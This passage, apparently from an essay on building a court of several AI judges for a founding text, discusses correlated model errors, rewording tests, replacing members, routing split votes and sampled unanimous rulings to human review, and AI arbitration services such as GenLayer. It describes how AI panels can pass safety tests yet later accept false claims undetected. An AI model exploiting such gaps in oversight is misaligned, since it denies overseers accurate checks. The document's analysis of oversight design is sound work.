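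Testing a bench on settled cases probably makes it look more independent than it is. On the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine judges had 2.67 effective votes, compared with 2.18 on the whole set. Most disputes that reach a court will be less clear than the test cases its designers wrote. Designers could narrow this gap by adding real disputes from similar institutions whose outcomes are no longer controversial.

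**Rewording tests.** The court can judge each case, or a sample of cases, under several neutral wordings and with the arguments in both orders. If the ruling changes, it depended on the presentation. This test needs no reference answers, so it also works on the hardest cases. But a court can pass it and still be consistently wrong.

The designers could give the same cases to the AI court and to several panels of experienced lawyers, then compare how often the AI court disagrees with each human panel with how often the human panels disagree with each other. If two human panels disagree on 20% of cases and the AI court disagrees with each of them on 22%, it differs from them about as much as they differ from each other. If it disagrees with each of them on 40%, it is reading the text differently from those lawyers, and the designers should find out why.

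The comparison can also cover how the votes split. Kohli estimates that people had about twice as many effective votes as the nine models on the language questions. If human panels often divide on cases that the AI court decides nine to nothing, the court's votes make those cases look less contested than they are. Lawyers who trained together may also share habits, so the designers should draw the human panels from more than one background.

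### Fixed members and replacements

A founding text may stay in force for decades, but developers replace their models within months. The court must either keep its original models or replace them with newer ones.

Permanent members make rulings more consistent over time, and whatever the court learns about their errors stays useful. But the errors also persist, so if the original members misread a clause, they will misread it in every case that raises it. Parties would also have years to learn which kinds of argument persuade these models.

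Keeping a member unchanged is difficult in practice. Liu warns that models running on a provider's servers may give different outputs after an update, and providers also withdraw old versions. To have permanent members, a court would have to use models with published weights and keep its own copies, which would exclude many of the strongest models.

A court that replaces its models can benefit from better ones, but a ruling may then depend on the year a party sued. If the court uses only one model, a single upgrade could change many rulings at once. In the Wolters Kluwer test, the new version of Claude ruled differently from its predecessor in 11 of 99 disputes.

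On the nine-model bench, replacing one member can change a ruling only when the vote is five to four and that member is in the majority. Under the table's assumptions, 12% of cases split five to four, and any given member is in the majority in five ninths of those, or about 7% of all cases. If the new member voted differently in 11% of cases, spread evenly, the replacement would change fewer than 1% of rulings. Changes of vote are more likely in close cases, so the figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 7%. A court that replaces members should therefore do so one at a time. It could also have each candidate decide past cases before taking its seat, and publish the rulings that the candidate's vote would have changed.

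Earlier tests of a panel lose their value when its members change, and they can also lose it when only the cases change. Zhou and Lin first tested a panel on claims that contradicted themselves and found no sign that the judges shared dangerous errors. They then began replacing the false claims with claims containing false numbers. After they had replaced a tenth, a new test on 95 true and 95 false claims flagged the panel as risky in nine of ten trials. After they had replaced all of them, the panel accepted 42.9% of the false claims, although its original test result was still low-risk.

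By analogy, a court that passed its tests in a year of disputes about voting procedure could be unreliable on property disputes the next year. It should repeat the tests on a schedule and whenever a new kind of case arrives, even if its members haven't changed.

### Sending split votes to people

Disagreement among the members shows, without any reference answer, that at least one of them is wrong or that the text allows more than one reading. Either is a good reason to ask a person. Split votes have been a useful warning in other fields. When Liu had several models write the same program, the programs passed later tests 95.2% of the time if all the models agreed and 52.9% of the time if they split.

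How many cases to send depends on how wide a split counts as a warning. The table continues the calculation for the nine-model bench.

| Votes that go to human review | Share of all cases | Share of the bench's errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 12% | 20% |
| 5–4 and 6–3 | 24% | 40% |
| 5–4, 6–3 and 7–2 | 38% | 58% |
| Every split vote | 56% | 78% |

Nearly half of the five-to-four rulings would be wrong, so reviewers with limited time should start there, though those rulings would contain only a fifth of the errors. In Kohli's experiment on sentence pairs, the nine judges disagreed on 68% of the questions. The panel was right on 63.1% of these, which contained about 90% of its errors. If a court with many hard cases sent every split ruling to people, it could end up sending them most of its cases and leaving the AI judges to decide only the easy ones.

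In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested a version of this arrangement for computer code. They had six models judge 492 database queries and tried every possible committee of those models. A committee accepted a query only if all its members called it correct, and the rest would go to a human programmer. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Performance varied widely among committees of the same size, and those with weaker models did worse. The study covers only 82 tasks on one type of database.

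### Why unanimous rulings need spot checks

Reviewing every split vote would miss the 22% of the nine-model bench's errors that are unanimous. Zhou and Lin measured this gap with a panel of three judges, which accepted 42.7% of claims with false numbers by majority vote. When they gave the same judges trusted evidence and rechecked only the claims on which the judges had split, the panel still accepted 20.1% of the false claims. When they rechecked every claim the panel had accepted, it accepted none. The second policy needed slightly more checks, about 454 per trial compared with 420.

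The difference arose because Zhou and Lin checked acceptances, since accepting a false claim was the error they cared about. A court could target its checks in the same way only if one kind of mistake were worse than the other. If its designers most feared that it would uphold abuses of power, people could review every ruling of "valid", including unanimous ones, but only the split rulings of "invalid". Human reviewers would be less reliable than the evidence in that experiment, which settled each claim.

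When a full review costs too much, people can check a random sample of unanimous rulings. Kohli's panel was wrong on 9.1% of its unanimous answers. At that rate, 20 random checks would include at least one wrong ruling 85% of the time. If 20 checks find no errors, that rules out only error rates above about 14%. Ruling out rates above 5% takes about 60 checks without an error. The reviewers should decide each sampled case before they see the court's ruling, because knowing that nine judges agreed might make them less willing to disagree.

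### Tribunals that already use AI

Private arbitration has moved faster than the courts. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a service for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses, and the association's product page now offers it for commercial cases too. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the steps:

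1. Both parties agree to use the service and submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises each party's case, and the party confirms or corrects the summary.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where needed, and issues the final award.

The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and reports that early tests resolved cases 20% to 25% faster. The second step addresses the risk of a slanted summary, which would also mislead every member of a bench of nine. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the tool as a "multi-agent architecture", but this may mean only that several components divide up the work, since the association mentions a single draft and no vote. The human arbitrator therefore has no split vote to show which drafts need the most care, and has to review every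 draft in full.

ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian dispute-resolution company, launched a similar service for small claims in August 2026. Its AI arbitrator makes findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound before the company releases the award. According to LawSites' *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025), the US start-up Arbitrus.ai first processes and classifies a case with a voting ensemble, a set of models whose votes it combines, and also uses large language models.

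The closest existing system to a mixed bench is GenLayer, a blockchain network that settles disputes over contracts written in ordinary language. Its documentation cites Condorcet's theorem. Computers called validators, which run different AI models, judge each case in this order:

1. One validator, the leader, proposes a result.
2. The others work out the case independently and submit encrypted votes, so none can copy another's.
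3. The validators reveal their votes, and the majority decides.
4. Anyone can appeal within a set period, and a new and larger group of validators then decides. The process can repeat, and the last result is irreversible.

A founding member of the project told DL News that the first group has five validators. Their votes are encrypted, which is a sensible way to keep members from influencing one another, and a court could do the same. In contrast, Nordstrom reports in *The future of automated justice* that the three models in the mock trial at UNC School of Law changed their opinions in response to one another's reasoning. Their unanimous acquittal was therefore weaker evidence than three separate votes would have been.

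Secret voting does not make the validators' errors independent. In *Semantic Consensus*, an essay on GenLayer, jmlago raises this problem for validators that all run the same model. Research on shared errors suggests that it also affects different models, to a lesser degree. If GenLayer's validators had the accuracy and correlation assumed for the nine-model bench, a panel of five would be right in 72.1% of cases, and an appeal to any number of additional validators would raise this to at most 73.2%. Such an appeal would uphold most of the first group's mistakes. An appeal to people, or to the same models with better evidence, would be more likely to correct them.

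The only tribunal described here that decides disputes by a vote of several models has no human judge in its standard procedure, while the two arbitration services with human reviewers describe no vote among models. A court for a founding text would probably want both a vote among models and human review. The reviewers have to do more than sign the ruling. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a decision in Canada set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious blunders. A court could address this by having its reviewers record their own view of a case before they read the bench's ruling.
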